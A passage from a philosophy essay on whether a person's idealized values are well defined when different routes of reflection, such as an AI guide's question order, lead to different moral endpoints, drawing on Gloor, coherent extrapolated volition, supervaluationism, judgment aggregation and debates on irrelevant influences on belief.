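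On this view, Ana's decision to make an endpoint hers is a fact about her that can favor it. This weakens the third premise, but only after she has decided. Before then, the assistant can't treat the values it predicts she will adopt as her idealized values, because the routes that lead to different values may also lead to different decisions. The first premise changes too, since she now partly decides her values instead of only discovering them through reflection.

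Whether people can create their own values is disputed. Callard (2018) sets out a dilemma in *The Problem of Self-Creation*. If a person's new values are continuous with their old ones, the person doesn't seem to have changed, but only to have worked out what they already valued. If the new values aren't continuous with the old ones, it is hard to see how the old self could be responsible for them. Callard answers that people can work towards values they don't yet fully grasp, as someone might take a music class to learn to love music. This explains how a person can take part in becoming someone new, but it doesn't show that Ana could arrive at only one set of values this way.

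A developer could show Ana both endpoints, with the reasons and routes behind them, and let her choose. This is much better than letting her settle on the demanding principle without knowing that a different first question might have led her to the lenient one. But she may not understand what each view is like to hold if she chooses before either session, and she is no longer neutral if she chooses after one of them. Sobel raises the same problem for a serial adviser, who compares whole lives by experiencing them one after another.

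Ana may also care a great deal which of the two people she becomes, unlike someone who flips a coin between two identical tins of soup. She can give reasons for her choice, such as wanting to be someone who doesn't look away from suffering. Those reasons can make sense of her choice without showing that the other one would have been a mistake.

### Gloor's account of under-defined values

Gloor allows for several endpoints from the start. He divides a reflection procedure into an environment, meaning the tools and options a person has, and a strategy for using them. His favourite environment is a comfortable place to think with a superintelligent AI adviser that is as neutral about values as possible. Users can run simulated copies of themselves, for example to see what they would value if they had read Peter Singer before a certain blog instead of after it. They could therefore test their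 reflection for path dependence while it was going on. At the end, they or a copy they trust would give the adviser a precise statement of their values.

If small differences in the set-up led someone to confidently adopt very different values, Gloor would say that their values are under-defined, meaning that all the facts about the person don't determine a unique set of values as theirs. On this view, the conclusion of the argument from multiple endpoints holds, but as a matter of degree. For example, Ana's values could be well-defined about cruelty but under-defined about aid.

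He expects a person's idealized values to be somewhat under-defined because the person must make so many decisions about how to reflect. Reflecting alone for years could make someone lonely, while reflecting with friends would give weight to the friends' values. If the outside world were paused and nobody needed rescuing, people might be less likely to build their lives around solving urgent problems. Gloor also mentions ordering effects and suggests a model in which a person grows more attached to their principles each time they reach equilibrium. Ana's growing confidence in the rule about promises had a similar effect.

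Gloor distinguishes open-minded strategies, which put off forming firm convictions to learn more, from conservative ones, which protect some convictions from the start. He thinks neither is always better. Setting up a reflection procedure requires convictions about which influences to trust, and people may be better placed to judge a familiar moral question than a plan for years of virtual-reality experiments. He therefore asks why people who can make the judgments needed to set up the procedure can't form some moral convictions equally early.

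This is a good argument against waiting for reflection to reveal the answer. But protecting a conviction doesn't make the result depend less on history, as Lang's adviser that drops anchor showed. If Ana commits to the demanding principle only because she read about the pond last month, a test that started today might find no path dependence, because her chance reading came before the test began.

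Gloor doesn't see under-defined values as a problem in themselves. He compares them to athletic fitness, which can mean a marathon runner's fitness or a sprinter's. An athlete can commit to marathons while knowing that sprinting is an equally good way to be fit. Gloor sees a problem only when people would have reflected differently if they had understood their situation. For example, someone might avoid forming convictions because they assume that a long reflection will uncover the one right answer, and then end up with whatever the last few steps happened to produce.

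The comparison fits Ana if she knows about both endpoints and is happy to commit to one, but less well if an assistant commits for her. An athlete who wanted to run marathons would have a complaint against a coach who secretly trained her as a sprinter, even though sprinters are fit too.

### Harmless and damaging dependence

Some differences between routes don't threaten Ana's claim to an endpoint. Suppose that in one session the guide asks what her holiday is for, and she remembers that she promised to take her father, who is ill. In the second session, the guide never asks. She ends the first session thinking it is permissible to take the holiday and the second thinking it is not. Her view depends on the route because only the first session brought up a relevant reason. If the guide asked the same question at the end of the second session, she would probably change her mind. This kind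 of dependence is harmless as long as someone brings up the missing reason.

Now suppose both sessions cover the same cases and reasons, but Ana accepts a principle when the guide calls it a special duty to people nearby and rejects it when the guide calls it permission to let a distant child die. This dependence is damaging because Ana thinks only reasons should settle her view, and she wouldn't cite the guide's choice of words as a reason.

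A developer can often tell these cases apart by giving each version of Ana the reasons and descriptions the other one had. If both then reach the same view, the difference was due to a missing reason or an unexamined description. Neither original session was ideal, so their disagreement doesn't support the second premise. But if Ana has seen both descriptions side by side and still sides with whichever she read last, there is no obvious improvement left to make, and neither endpoint has a better claim to be hers on that question.

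Other cases are harder to classify. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, free of falsehoods and errors of logic, would turn her into an egoist. She might see the novel as brainwashing now and as a revelation after reading it. Full information seems to require that ideal reflection include reading the novel, but her present values give her a reason not to read it.

One suggestion is to ask whether the same method could have persuaded Ana of anything. Carlsmith thinks this test counts against some influences but isn't enough on its own. People grow attached to whichever town they grew up in, and few regard that as brainwashing, while a manipulative book might work only because of what it says. For Ana's guide, it may be more useful to ask whether she could learn exactly how a step influenced her and still accept the result. That would expose the effect of wording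 in her case, but it wouldn't settle the case of the novel, whose readers might know exactly how it changed them and be glad of it.

### What consent to the route adds

If no route is privileged, a guide might ask Ana to agree to one. Shemmer's discussion of advice helps show what her agreement would achieve. He argues that an ideal adviser must respect the actual person's autonomy and, at a minimum, shouldn't give advice that the person couldn't reasonably accept even in principle. She doesn't have to understand the justification herself, but someone she has good reason to trust must be able to. The convert's advice can fail this test. Following it may look desirable from within his new faith, but the facts didn't require his conversion, and it may be unreasonable for his actual self to convert just because he recommends it.

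To pass the test, the guide must be able to justify the step to Ana as she was before, or to someone she trusted then. Her approval afterwards isn't enough, because a session that changed her values might also have produced her approval. The guide could explain, for instance, that it starts with the pond because most people find that case clear, but it couldn't justify describing a principle flatteringly just because that makes people accept it.

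What Ana consents to in advance depends on what she knows. If she knows only that an AI will ask her questions, she hasn't agreed to let their order decide how much she gives away. If she knows that the order may matter, she has accepted a risk, as a patient accepts the risks of an operation. If she knows that the pond-first session would leave her with the demanding principle and the other session with the lenient one, choosing a session is nearly the same as choosing a principle.

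Informed consent can therefore make the guide's influence on her legitimate, but it can't show that the resulting endpoint is what she would value on ideal reflection, because she might have given equally informed consent to the other session. The assistant could then say that it was giving away a third of her income because she had chosen a process she knew might lead to this and had accepted the result, but it couldn't claim to have discovered that she had valued this all along.

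## Treating what the endpoints share as the person's values

Even if neither of Ana's endpoints counts as her idealized values, the two have a lot in common. Suppose she earns £45,000 a year. After the pond-first session she would give away a third of it, £15,000, and after the holiday-first session she would give £200. At both endpoints she accepts that she should give at least £200 and that she must not torture anyone for fun.

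This suggests a more modest definition. A claim is part of Ana's idealized values if she would endorse it at every acceptable endpoint, and is excluded from them if she would reject it at every one. Otherwise, it is indeterminate whether she would endorse the claim on reflection, and no further facts about her would settle this.

### A model from the logic of vagueness

Philosophers have used the same structure to explain vague words. "Tall" has no exact boundary, but people could give it one, for example by counting everyone over 180 cm as tall. Such a sharpened meaning is called a precisification. According to supervaluationism (Varzi 2007, *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*), a statement is true if it is true on every admissible precisification, false if it is false on every one, and has no truth value otherwise. A man of two metres is tall wherever anyone could sensibly draw the line,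 so it is true that he is tall. Whether a man of 179 cm is tall depends on where the line is drawn, so the statement that he is tall is neither true nor false.

In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine gives a reason for accepting this gap. Making a sentence more precise should preserve any truth value it already has. A vague sentence can be made precise in ways that make it true and in ways that make it false, so it must have been neither before. The same may be true of Ana's values. If reflection only clarified them, it would preserve any answer they already contained. Acceptable routes lead her both to the demanding principle and away from it, so her values would have contained neither answer. But reflection also corrects people and can remove a value they held, so the parallel works best for questions that Ana had never settled.

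The model has the odd consequence that Ana's idealized values include the claim that there is an exact amount she should give, but don't include any particular amount. At every endpoint she thinks she should give an exact amount, but the amount differs between endpoints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for the word "child". Supervaluationists have to say that everyone who grows up stops being a child on some particular day, and then add that they don't mean there is a sharp threshold. Similarly, Ana's assistant shouldn't conclude that it could find the right amount by asking her more questions.

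### Coherent extrapolated volition

An early proposal along these lines came from AI research. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that a superintelligent AI serving humanity should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be, to the extent that these wants agree.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Other questions would take Fred years of learning to answer, and Yudkowsky expected that different possible future Freds would probably answer them differently.

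He called this spread. A person's extrapolated wishes have spread when they are unpredictable, random or too hard to compute, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred wouldn't want a banana once he had one but would complain if he didn't get one. Ana's two endpoints are a case of spread, because each is consistent. Her wishes would be muddled if she would regret both giving the money away and keeping it.

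Yudkowsky's notion of spread includes both outcomes that depend on chance and outcomes that are already fixed but unknown. More computing power might remove the spread that comes from ignorance, but it wouldn't help if Ana's values leave the question open.

Where the results diverge, Yudkowsky would have the system leave options open and wait for people to decide. If spread and muddle are too great for the AI to extrapolate at all, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. He also accepted that there might be nothing humanity wants in this sense.

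Yudkowsky's proposal requires more agreement to encourage an action than to prevent one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this might not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecake they have.

This is looser than supervaluation, because agreement comes in degrees. A strong and clear preference among 10% of people might counter a weak and muddled one among 60%. Yudkowsky also relied on large numbers of people. An AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would accept some claim, even if it couldn't predict any one person's view. Ana is only one person, so her spread can't average out.

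Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, distinguishes local from general disagreement. If people's extrapolated wishes diverge about pizza toppings, the AI should leave pizza toppings alone and still protect people from being killed. If their wishes seem to diverge about everything, the designers have probably chosen a bad definition and should rethink it.

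### Voting among the endpoints

Since full agreement may settle very little, a developer might prefer to follow the majority. Suppose more tests show that Ana's lenient principle comes in two versions. In one, she needn't help if other people could. In the other, she needn't help people who are far away. She now has three endpoints, which differ over two claims:

- p: distance makes no difference to what she owes strangers.
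- q: the presence of other people who could help makes no difference either.

| Endpoint | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other helpers matter | Yes | No | No |
| Distance matters | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If we require unanimity, none of the three claims is settled. Majority voting settles all three, but inconsistently, because most endpoints accept p, most accept q, and most reject their conjunction. Each endpoint is consistent, so the contradiction comes from the voting.

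Grossi's example of a hiring committee has the same pattern of answers. Researchers on judgment aggregation, the study of how groups combine their members' judgments, call this pattern the discursive dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, the field grew out of a similar paradox about courts. List and Pettit then proved a more general result, which Mongin (2017), in *Judgment Aggregation*, calls the first of many impossibility theorems. Roughly, no voting rule that treats all voters alike and all claims alike can always combine consistent individual views into a group view that is both consistent and complete.

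Unanimity avoids contradiction by leaving some questions unsettled. Every endpoint contains all the shared claims, so those claims are consistent if the endpoints are. Unanimity also settles a claim that the table doesn't show. Ana accepts "p or q" at every endpoint, so it is determinate that at least one of the two features makes no difference, but not which one.

### Choosing the endpoint closest to the others

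The developer could avoid the contradiction by choosing a whole endpoint, the one with the smallest total distance from the others. The usual measure, Hamming distance, counts the claims on which two sets of views disagree. The demanding endpoint differs from each of the other two endpoints on two claims, and those endpoints differ from each other on two claims, p and q. Every endpoint therefore has a total distance of 4, so all three tie.

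Duddy and Piggins (2012), in *A measure of distance between judgment sets*, propose a different measure that breaks the tie. It counts the steps between two sets of views along a chain of consistent sets. Two sets are one step apart if no other consistent set preserves everything they agree on. The demanding endpoint is then one step from each of the others, because if Ana accepts p, changing her mind about q also changes her mind about the conjunction. The other two endpoints are two steps apart. The demanding endpoint wins because its distances to the others add up to 2, while the total for each of the other endpoints is 3.

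The result under Hamming distance also depends on which claims the guide has recorded. If it leaves out "p and q", the demanding endpoint is closest to the others, again with a total of 2 against 3. If it adds Ana's verdict on the holiday, which she condemns only at the demanding endpoint, that endpoint's total is 6 and the two lenient ones have 5 each. A guide could therefore change which endpoint is closest by asking one more question, even if Ana's answer follows from what she has already said.

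### Whether the endpoints share enough

The shared part may be too small to guide action. Adding endpoints can shrink it but never enlarge it. In Freivogel's simulations, every sentence appeared in some equilibrium, and so did its negation, though this rarely happened when all the equilibria came from one starting set. A commenter on the online post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that agreement becomes harder the further one extrapolates, and would first look for what people agree on and then extrapolate.

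But people can share many practical conclusions without sharing a principle. At both of her original endpoints, Ana might think that whatever she gives should go where it saves the most lives. The assistant could then choose between charities without knowing how much she should give. Yudkowsky similarly thought that a limited set of emergency measures might need only a rough extrapolation, because people's wishes would mostly agree about them.

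This is a good reply for an assistant with limited tasks, but it doesn't help decide the amount, because the endpoints agree on only the first £200 of the £15,000.

### Which routes to admit

What the endpoints share also depends on which routes count as acceptable. If the company behind the guide allowed only pond-first sessions, the demanding principle would become a determinate part of Ana's values. If it also allowed sessions in which the guide flattered her or hid objections, the endpoints might share almost nothing. The corresponding question about language is which precisifications are admissible, and Varzi calls it notoriously difficult.

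The developer can limit this problem by agreeing with Ana on the conditions for an acceptable route before seeing any endpoints. Some routes will still be doubtful, so the developer can calculate the shared part both with and without them. If a claim is shared even when every doubtful route is included, it doesn't depend on which of those routes are acceptable. The assistant should treat claims that are shared only when doubtful routes are excluded as provisional, because they are less secure.

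Yudkowsky would allow some searching for conditions under which the endpoints agree, but only among a few plausible definitions, and not for an answer the programmers like. He thinks the search should stop at an adequate result without forcing agreement where there is none, and that a person should check the answer. In his example, the system varies how far it extrapolates and tries two orders of evaluation. Arbital warns that if designers needed a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden. Similarly, a developer who kept removing routes until Ana's endpoints agreed would have little reason to trust the agreement.

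### Weighting endpoints by how often they occur

If a value counts only when every endpoint includes it, an endpoint that appears in one run out of a thousand can rule it out. Giving more weight to endpoints that occur more often would solve this, but the frequencies partly reflect the guide's habits. Suppose every session that opens with the pond case ends with the demanding principle, and every session that opens with the holiday case ends with the lenient one. If the guide opens with the pond case 90% of the time, the demanding principle gets 90% of the weight.

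The developer could instead give each opening equal weight. But if the guide has two emergency openings (a pond and a burning house) and one everyday opening, the demanding principle might get two-thirds of the weight. Adding another everyday opening would reduce its share to half. The developer has to decide what counts as a separate route, and Ana's values don't determine the answer.

A defender of weighting could respond by accepting only claims that score at least 95% under every reasonable set of weights. A one-in-a-thousand endpoint could then usually no longer block a claim, and the guide's favourite opening would matter much less. This is probably the best version of the idea, but it can still produce contradictions. Suppose there are 20 equally common endpoints and 20 claims, and at each endpoint Ana rejects a different claim and accepts the other 19. Each claim scores 95%, and "at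 least one of these claims is false" scores 100%. The assistant would have to accept all 21 claims, even though they can't all be true.

It is also unclear why an endpoint should have more authority because reflection reaches it more often. When jurors vote on whether someone is guilty, the count can be evidence of the truth. *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* (Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, 2009) assesses voting methods by how well they find the right answer, assuming there is one. If Ana's values are indeterminate, there is no right answer for the endpoints to be evidence of. The frequencies would still help the assistant predict what she will come to think, but not determine which endpoint has a better claim to be hers.

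### Decisions that cannot wait

Suppose a donor will match any gift that arrives before midnight, and Ana is on a flight and out of contact until the morning. The assistant has access to her money and knows about both original endpoints.

| Rule | What the assistant does tonight |
|---|---|
| Act only on what is shared | Gives £200 and leaves the rest in her current account |
| Keep options open | Gives £200 and sets the other £14,800 aside |
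| Let Ana choose | Waits for her to land and misses the match |
| Compromise | Gives £7,600, halfway between the two amounts |

Acting only on what the endpoints share isn't neutral, because giving £200 is exactly what Ana would do at the lenient endpoint. Yudkowsky's caution about positive action doesn't settle the matter, because how it applies depends on how the action is described. The assistant would need strong agreement to "give away £14,800", but perhaps less to "prevent several deaths". Caution makes more sense when only one option is irreversible, but here both are to some extent, since the charity won't return the money and a child who dies this year won't benefit from a gift next year.

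Setting the money aside is better than leaving it where Ana might spend it by accident. It also follows Yudkowsky's advice, on the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, that the AI should hold acceptable avenues open and "not try to decide itself". Whether waiting is better depends on what might happen in the meantime. If Ana can decide tomorrow, she loses only the match by waiting a day. But if the assistant is waiting for more reflection to reveal a single answer, that answer may never come, and a long enough delay has the same effect as deciding to give £200.

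Ana's own choice has the best claim to authority, since it can partly settle who she becomes. Arbital discusses a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once, serve whichever the person would enjoy most, or let them pick and only check that the pizza isn't poisoned. The helper could also work out what the person would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular. But if that answer varied greatly with how the helper explained the problem, Arbital recommends returning to one of the simpler options. Likewise, if Ana's choice between the endpoints changes with each new explanation, the assistant should stop explaining and ask her directly how much she wants to give.

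Compromise works best for things that come in amounts. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* suggests looking for a solution that is good enough across the range of possible wishes, even if it isn't the best for any of them. If Ana would tolerate any gift above £5,000 at the demanding endpoint and any gift below £8,000 at the lenient one, £7,600 would be acceptable at both endpoints. If her limit at the lenient endpoint were £1,000, no amount would be acceptable at both.

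Compromising one case at a time can also lead to a view that Ana doesn't hold at any endpoint. In the example with three endpoints, suppose that either feature, if it matters, is enough to excuse her from helping. By majority, she must then help a distant child whom only she can save, and a nearby child whom others could save. She may decline only when the child is far away and others could help. This policy is consistent, but it treats both distance and the presence of other helpers as relevant, which contradicts "p or q", the one claim about these features that she accepts at every endpoint.

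More elaborate compromises imitate bargaining. In Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, delegates represent rival moral views and use their limited influence on the decisions they care about most. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor says people who can't decide between several defensible views might use such a parliament, but only as an improvised way to handle their indecision.

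The outcome depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. In Bostrom's original version, a randomly chosen delegate would then decide everything. In a correction added to Arbital's account in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with a serious objection to this rule. Suppose 1% of delegates want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. If bargaining fails, the others' expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. They would therefore accept a deal that gave them nothing, and the 1% would control the future. Ana probably has no endpoint that hostile, but a rare fanatical one could gain too much influence in the same way.

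People often compromise or flip a coin to be fair to one another, but Ana's endpoints aren't people, so the assistant doesn't owe them fair shares of her money. It owes Ana an action she could accept when she lands, and she is the best person to say in advance what that would be. Before the flight, the assistant could tell her about both endpoints and ask her to set a limit on what it may give without consulting her. Her answer might also depend on how it asked, but she would at least have set the limit herself, and she could change it later.

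## What to believe on learning that another path leads elsewhere

Suppose Ana has finished the pond-first session, accepts the demanding principle and finds the argument for it convincing. The developer then tells her that if the guide had started with the holiday, she would have settled on the lenient principle and found it equally convincing. This news might be a reason for her to be less sure that she must give away a third of her income, even though it isn't about charity or drowning children.

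It matters why the sessions ended differently. In one version of the story, they covered different reasons, because only the holiday-first guide asked whether Ana would have to give again next month and every month after that. In the other version, they covered the same cases and reasons in a different order.

### Cohen's worry about Oxford

In 2000, the philosopher G. A. Cohen described a similar discovery about himself. As a graduate student at Oxford, he came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, the idea that some sentences are true purely because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") while others are true because of how the world is. W. V. Quine had attacked the distinction at Harvard, and Cohen thought he would have rejected it if he had studied there. This disturbed him, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound. He had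 the same worry about his political convictions, since he had grown up in a communist family in Montreal.

Cohen could only guess how studying at Harvard would have changed his views, but the developer can show Ana records of simulated sessions. A different first question is also a much smaller change than several years at another university, so it is harder for her to believe that one route taught her more than the other.

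### White on when causes matter

Many explanations of why someone holds a belief give no reason to doubt it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. This memory supports the belief as well as causing it. The worrying explanations are those that cite a cause that doesn't support the belief, such as which university the person attended.

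White argues that even these explanations give no reason for doubt by themselves. They matter when they are evidence that the person has made a mistake, or when they draw attention to disagreement with people who are just as well placed to judge. On this view, Cohen should be troubled that able philosophers at Harvard rejected the distinction, but someone who would have accepted it at either university should be just as troubled.

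If Ana's two sessions covered different reasons, learning that the other one ended elsewhere is evidence that she may have missed something, and she can have the guide ask her the question she missed. She might then change her mind, or she might decide that having to give every month makes no difference. The holiday-first Ana, after hearing everything from the pond-first session, might still prefer the lenient principle. Both would then have heard the same reasons, and only the order in which they heard them would be left to explain their disagreement.

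If the two sessions differed only in order, the other Ana knows everything Ana knows and still disagrees with her. Her disagreement matters even though she never existed, because the simulations show how easily sessions like the one that gave Ana her view lead to opposite conclusions. Merely imagining someone who disagrees wouldn't show that, since we can imagine a person who rejects almost any belief.

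An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose Ana was undecided before the session, at 50%, and thought it would lead her to the correct principle 90% of the time. Being convinced by it would then raise her confidence in the demanding principle to 90%. Now she learns that a pond-first session would convince her 90% of the time if the principle were correct and 80% of the time if it weren't. Her confidence should then be

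(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

No developer could measure these rates without already knowing which principle was correct. The calculation also uses only the fact that the session convinced Ana and leaves out the reasons she heard.

Vavova argues in *Irrelevant Influences* that evidence of an irrelevant influence undermines a belief only when it gives the person good independent reason to think they are mistaken. Lacking independent proof of one's reliability isn't enough, because nobody could show that their moral judgment is reliable without using any of it. Ana can set aside her views about aid and still rely on her other beliefs, including that the strength of an argument doesn't depend on which case came first. The simulations therefore give her some independent reason to doubt her views about aid.

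### Schoenfield's defence of keeping the belief

In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) argues that people can often keep their beliefs after learning about such influences. She relies on permissivism, the view that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational opinion. For example, palaeontologists who have read the same papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and they may all be rational. The opposing view, uniqueness, implies that there is an exact number of black ravens someone must see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black. Schoenfield finds it implausible that being rational would let anyone work out that this number is, say, 28.

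Schoenfield also answers an objection from White about two pills, one that would make a person believe a claim and one that would make them reject it. If both beliefs are rational, it seems that taking a pill at random would be as good as studying the evidence. Schoenfield replies that people weigh evidence by their own standards, and that having standards involves expecting them to lead to the truth. A person can therefore think someone else's standards are just as rational and still expect to do better with her own. That person can't justify her standards without relying on them, but neither can a defender of uniqueness.

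Schoenfield then asks what is wrong with irrelevant influences. Suppose a student solves a logic problem, then learns that her teacher tossed a coin to decide whether to slip her a drug that nearly always makes people get such problems wrong. She should be less confident in her answer, and either of two principles would explain why. Both require her to set aside her reasoning about the problem and consider how likely it was to go wrong.

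- Rational independence: if there was a significant chance that her belief would be irrational, she should be much less confident in it.
- Truth independence: if there was a significant chance that her belief would be false, she should be much less confident in it.

The two principles have different implications for a woman who believes in God because she grew up in a religious community, and who would have become an atheist elsewhere on the same evidence. Schoenfield assumes that both responses are rational. The woman's view on God's existence would then have been rational wherever she grew up, so rational independence permits her to keep it. But there was a significant chance that her view would be false, so truth independence requires her to be less confident.

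To show that truth independence is wrong, Schoenfield imagines a perfectly rational man who considers the same arguments alone in a cave, with no community to influence him, and concludes that God exists. He knows that the evidence also permits atheism. Once he sets aside his reasoning, he has no grounds for expecting that he picked the correct one of the two rational answers. Truth independence therefore requires him to give up his belief as well, although nothing irrelevant has influenced him. A permissivist has to reject the principle, because it would rule out every case in which the evidence permits two opinions.

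The calculation that lowered Ana's confidence to 53% relied on truth independence. If the evidence about aid permits both principles, Schoenfield would say that Ana may count the reasons she heard and needn't lower her confidence that far.

### Whether the defence covers Ana

If the sessions covered different reasons, the two Anas have different evidence, so both could be rational even if permissivism is false. Schoenfield's view of deferring to others is more useful here. She thinks people should already believe what they know their better-informed future selves will rationally believe, as long as their standards stay the same. The same reasoning seems to apply to a better-informed self on another route. If the holiday-first Ana heard everything the pond-first Ana did and one more question, the pond-first Ana should move towards her view even before hearing the question. But usually each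 will have heard something the other hasn't, and then neither has grounds to defer until they have exchanged reasons.

If only the order differed, the defence is weaker than it looks. Schoenfield holds that no single set of standards supports both a claim and its denial on the same evidence. Two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree only if their standards differ, and Ana began both sessions with the same standards. That leaves a few possibilities:

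- Her standards favoured one of the principles all along. One session then led her to a conclusion that her own standards reject. Unless she can tell which session it was, she should be much less confident.
- Her standards were silent, and each session added something to them. For example, starting with the pond may have led her to give emergencies more weight. Both endpoints could then be rational, and she may keep hers.
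- Her standards treat the reasons as evenly balanced, and still do. She should then suspend judgment, because she can't claim that her own way of weighing the evidence favours her conclusion.

Schoenfield is more confident that the religious believer may keep a belief from childhood than that Cohen may keep one from graduate school. Childhood beliefs shape much of what a person later thinks, so they are likely to fit with the person's other beliefs. A belief formed in graduate school is more likely to conflict with standards the person already had, and the person may not notice the conflict. Ana formed her belief this afternoon, so by this reasoning she has even weaker grounds than Cohen for keeping it. She should at least check whether the argument for the demanding principle meets the standards she held this morning.

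Schoenfield thinks someone who cares about the truth should refuse a pill that would change her standards, but needn't worry if she learns she has already taken one. So the second possibility also has the odd consequence that Ana might have good reason to refuse a session that would change how she weighs reasons, but no reason afterwards to distrust its result. As Schoenfield explains, this is consistent because Ana judges by different standards before and after the session.

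Cases in which only the order differs may be rarer than they seem. People tend to look harder for flaws in arguments against views they already hold. The pond-first Ana already holds the demanding principle when she hears the case for the lenient one, so she may think of an objection that never occurs to the holiday-first Ana. She would then have considered different reasons in the two sessions, even though the guide presented the same ones. Reading the other transcript would help her find out whether this happened. If the holiday-first Ana overlooked a good objection, that is a reason to prefer the demanding principle, and it doesn't depend on which session came first.

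### Whether the method is too weak to justify anything

Kelly and McGrath raised a related problem for reflective equilibrium itself in 2010. They granted for the sake of argument that any one person using the method would converge on a single set of views, but objected that people with different starting judgments could follow it perfectly and still reach radically different views. If moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks, the method doesn't seem to be enough for finding them.

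They also questioned whether the method justifies even the views that survive it. Like the bigot with perfectly coherent views, a man who is calmly confident that people are occasionally required to kill at random could reach reflective equilibrium, but it is hard to believe he would be justified. Rawls excludes judgments people make when frightened, so a defender might reply that someone who wants people to use the method can't also want them to live in constant fear. But occasional killings might leave people calm enough to reflect.

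Baumgaertner and Lassiter report that Kelly and McGrath conclude that reflection should start from all and only the judgments the person is already justified in holding. This excludes the killer's judgment, but it means that much of the justification happens before reflection begins. *Reflective equilibrium and moral objectivity* (2017) describes an old dilemma for the method: either it leads to relativism, or it is intuitionism in disguise. Intuitionists think people can know some moral truths without inferring them from anything else. Restricting the starting judgments avoids relativism but makes the method look more like intuitionism.

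The restriction doesn't help Ana, because both her sessions started from the same judgments, and she may have been justified in holding all of them. Her problem is the one Kelly and McGrath set aside.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter, whose simulated agents could diverge even from identical starting points, point out that agreement can also mislead. Two people may reach the same endpoint only because they made similar choices along the way. So even if all of Ana's sessions had agreed, their agreement would be good evidence for her view only if she had made substantially different choices in them.

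### Living with more than one justified endpoint

Pluralists reply that justification doesn't require a unique endpoint. Elgin takes this position, and Freivogel adopts it partly because his simulations often produced several equilibria. On this view, Ana can be justified in accepting the demanding principle even though she would have been equally justified in accepting the lenient one. Freivogel recommends reporting an equilibrium together with the situation in which someone reached it, including the initial commitments, the background arguments and the weights given to account, systematicity and faithfulness.

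A pluralist can explain why Ana and Ben reached different views by pointing to their different situations, but that doesn't explain why Ana reached different views in her two sessions, because her situation was the same in both. The pluralist could count the order of the questions as part of her situation, but then saying that a view is justified relative to her situation would mean little more than that she reached it by a particular route.

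Pluralism also leaves open how confident Ana should be. If she knows that everything she has considered supports two incompatible principles equally well, she has no reason to think hers is more likely to be true. Since she has to give some amount, she could still adopt hers as a policy without believing that the lenient principle is mistaken.

Scanlon and Tersman think learning that an equally careful person has reached a different equilibrium can disturb one's own, and is a reason to keep reflecting. Brun, Betz and Beisbart describe Tersman's more specific proposal that if a peer (someone equally well placed to judge) rejects a person's judgment, it isn't a considered judgment and the person shouldn't use it as a starting point. People who follow this rule are less likely to reach radically different equilibria.

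Critics object that when people disagree about a lot, it is hard to find positive evidence that they are peers. This is less of a problem for Ana if the simulation is accurate, because her simulated counterpart started with all her commitments. But Tersman acknowledges that dropping disputed judgments makes a unique equilibrium less likely, because people with fewer judgments to work from face more choices that those judgments don't settle. If Ana resolves the disagreement with her counterpart by dropping her judgments about the holiday and monthly giving, she may be left with only her judgment about the pond, which several rival principles fit equally well.

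Once Ana has heard everything the other Ana heard, more hours with the guide may only add new choices, and their order could affect her too.

### What would make a moral claim true

How much the other endpoint should trouble Ana also depends on what she thinks makes moral claims true. For a moral realist, at least one of the two sessions led to an error. This gives Ana reason to doubt that she has found the correct answer, but not that one exists. A realist can also accept pluralism about justification, since two people can both be rational even when only one of them is right.

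Some realists need reflection to converge. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* discusses "convergentist" realists, who concede that one kind of moral disagreement would count against realism but deny that actual disagreements are of that kind. Fitzpatrick, for example, defends them by arguing that the people who disagree didn't form their views through reflective equilibrium. The paper replies that this explanation requires reflective equilibrium to produce convergence. If Ana can reach either principle by following the method without mistakes, Fitzpatrick's explanation faces a problem on questions about aid, because the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the method.

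A realist doesn't need a unique endpoint, though. If 95 of 100 permitted routes led to the correct principle, Ana could reasonably trust the method despite the other five. A unique endpoint wouldn't be enough either, since every route could lead to the same mistake.

Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what people would accept from some standpoint or through some procedure. Kantian constructivists think every rational agent shares the relevant standpoint, so if a moral question has an answer, faultless reflection must lead everyone to it. Humean constructivists, such as Sharon Street, think the standpoint consists of each person's own values. On this view, Ana and Ben can reach different conclusions about what they ought to do and both be correct.

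Whether both of Ana's endpoints can be correct depends on which of her values determine what is correct for her. If it's the values she began with, the two principles can't both be correct, because she began both sessions with the same values. If it's the values she has now, each principle can be correct for the Ana who accepts it, but then the session helped create the standpoint from which she judges its result.

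A simple subjectivist goes further and says that a moral claim is true for Ana if she currently approves of what it recommends. On this view, she can be wrong only about her own attitudes, and learning about the other session gives her no reason to think she has misjudged those. The drawback is that she also can't say her own session corrected her moral view, because whatever she approved of this morning was right for her then.

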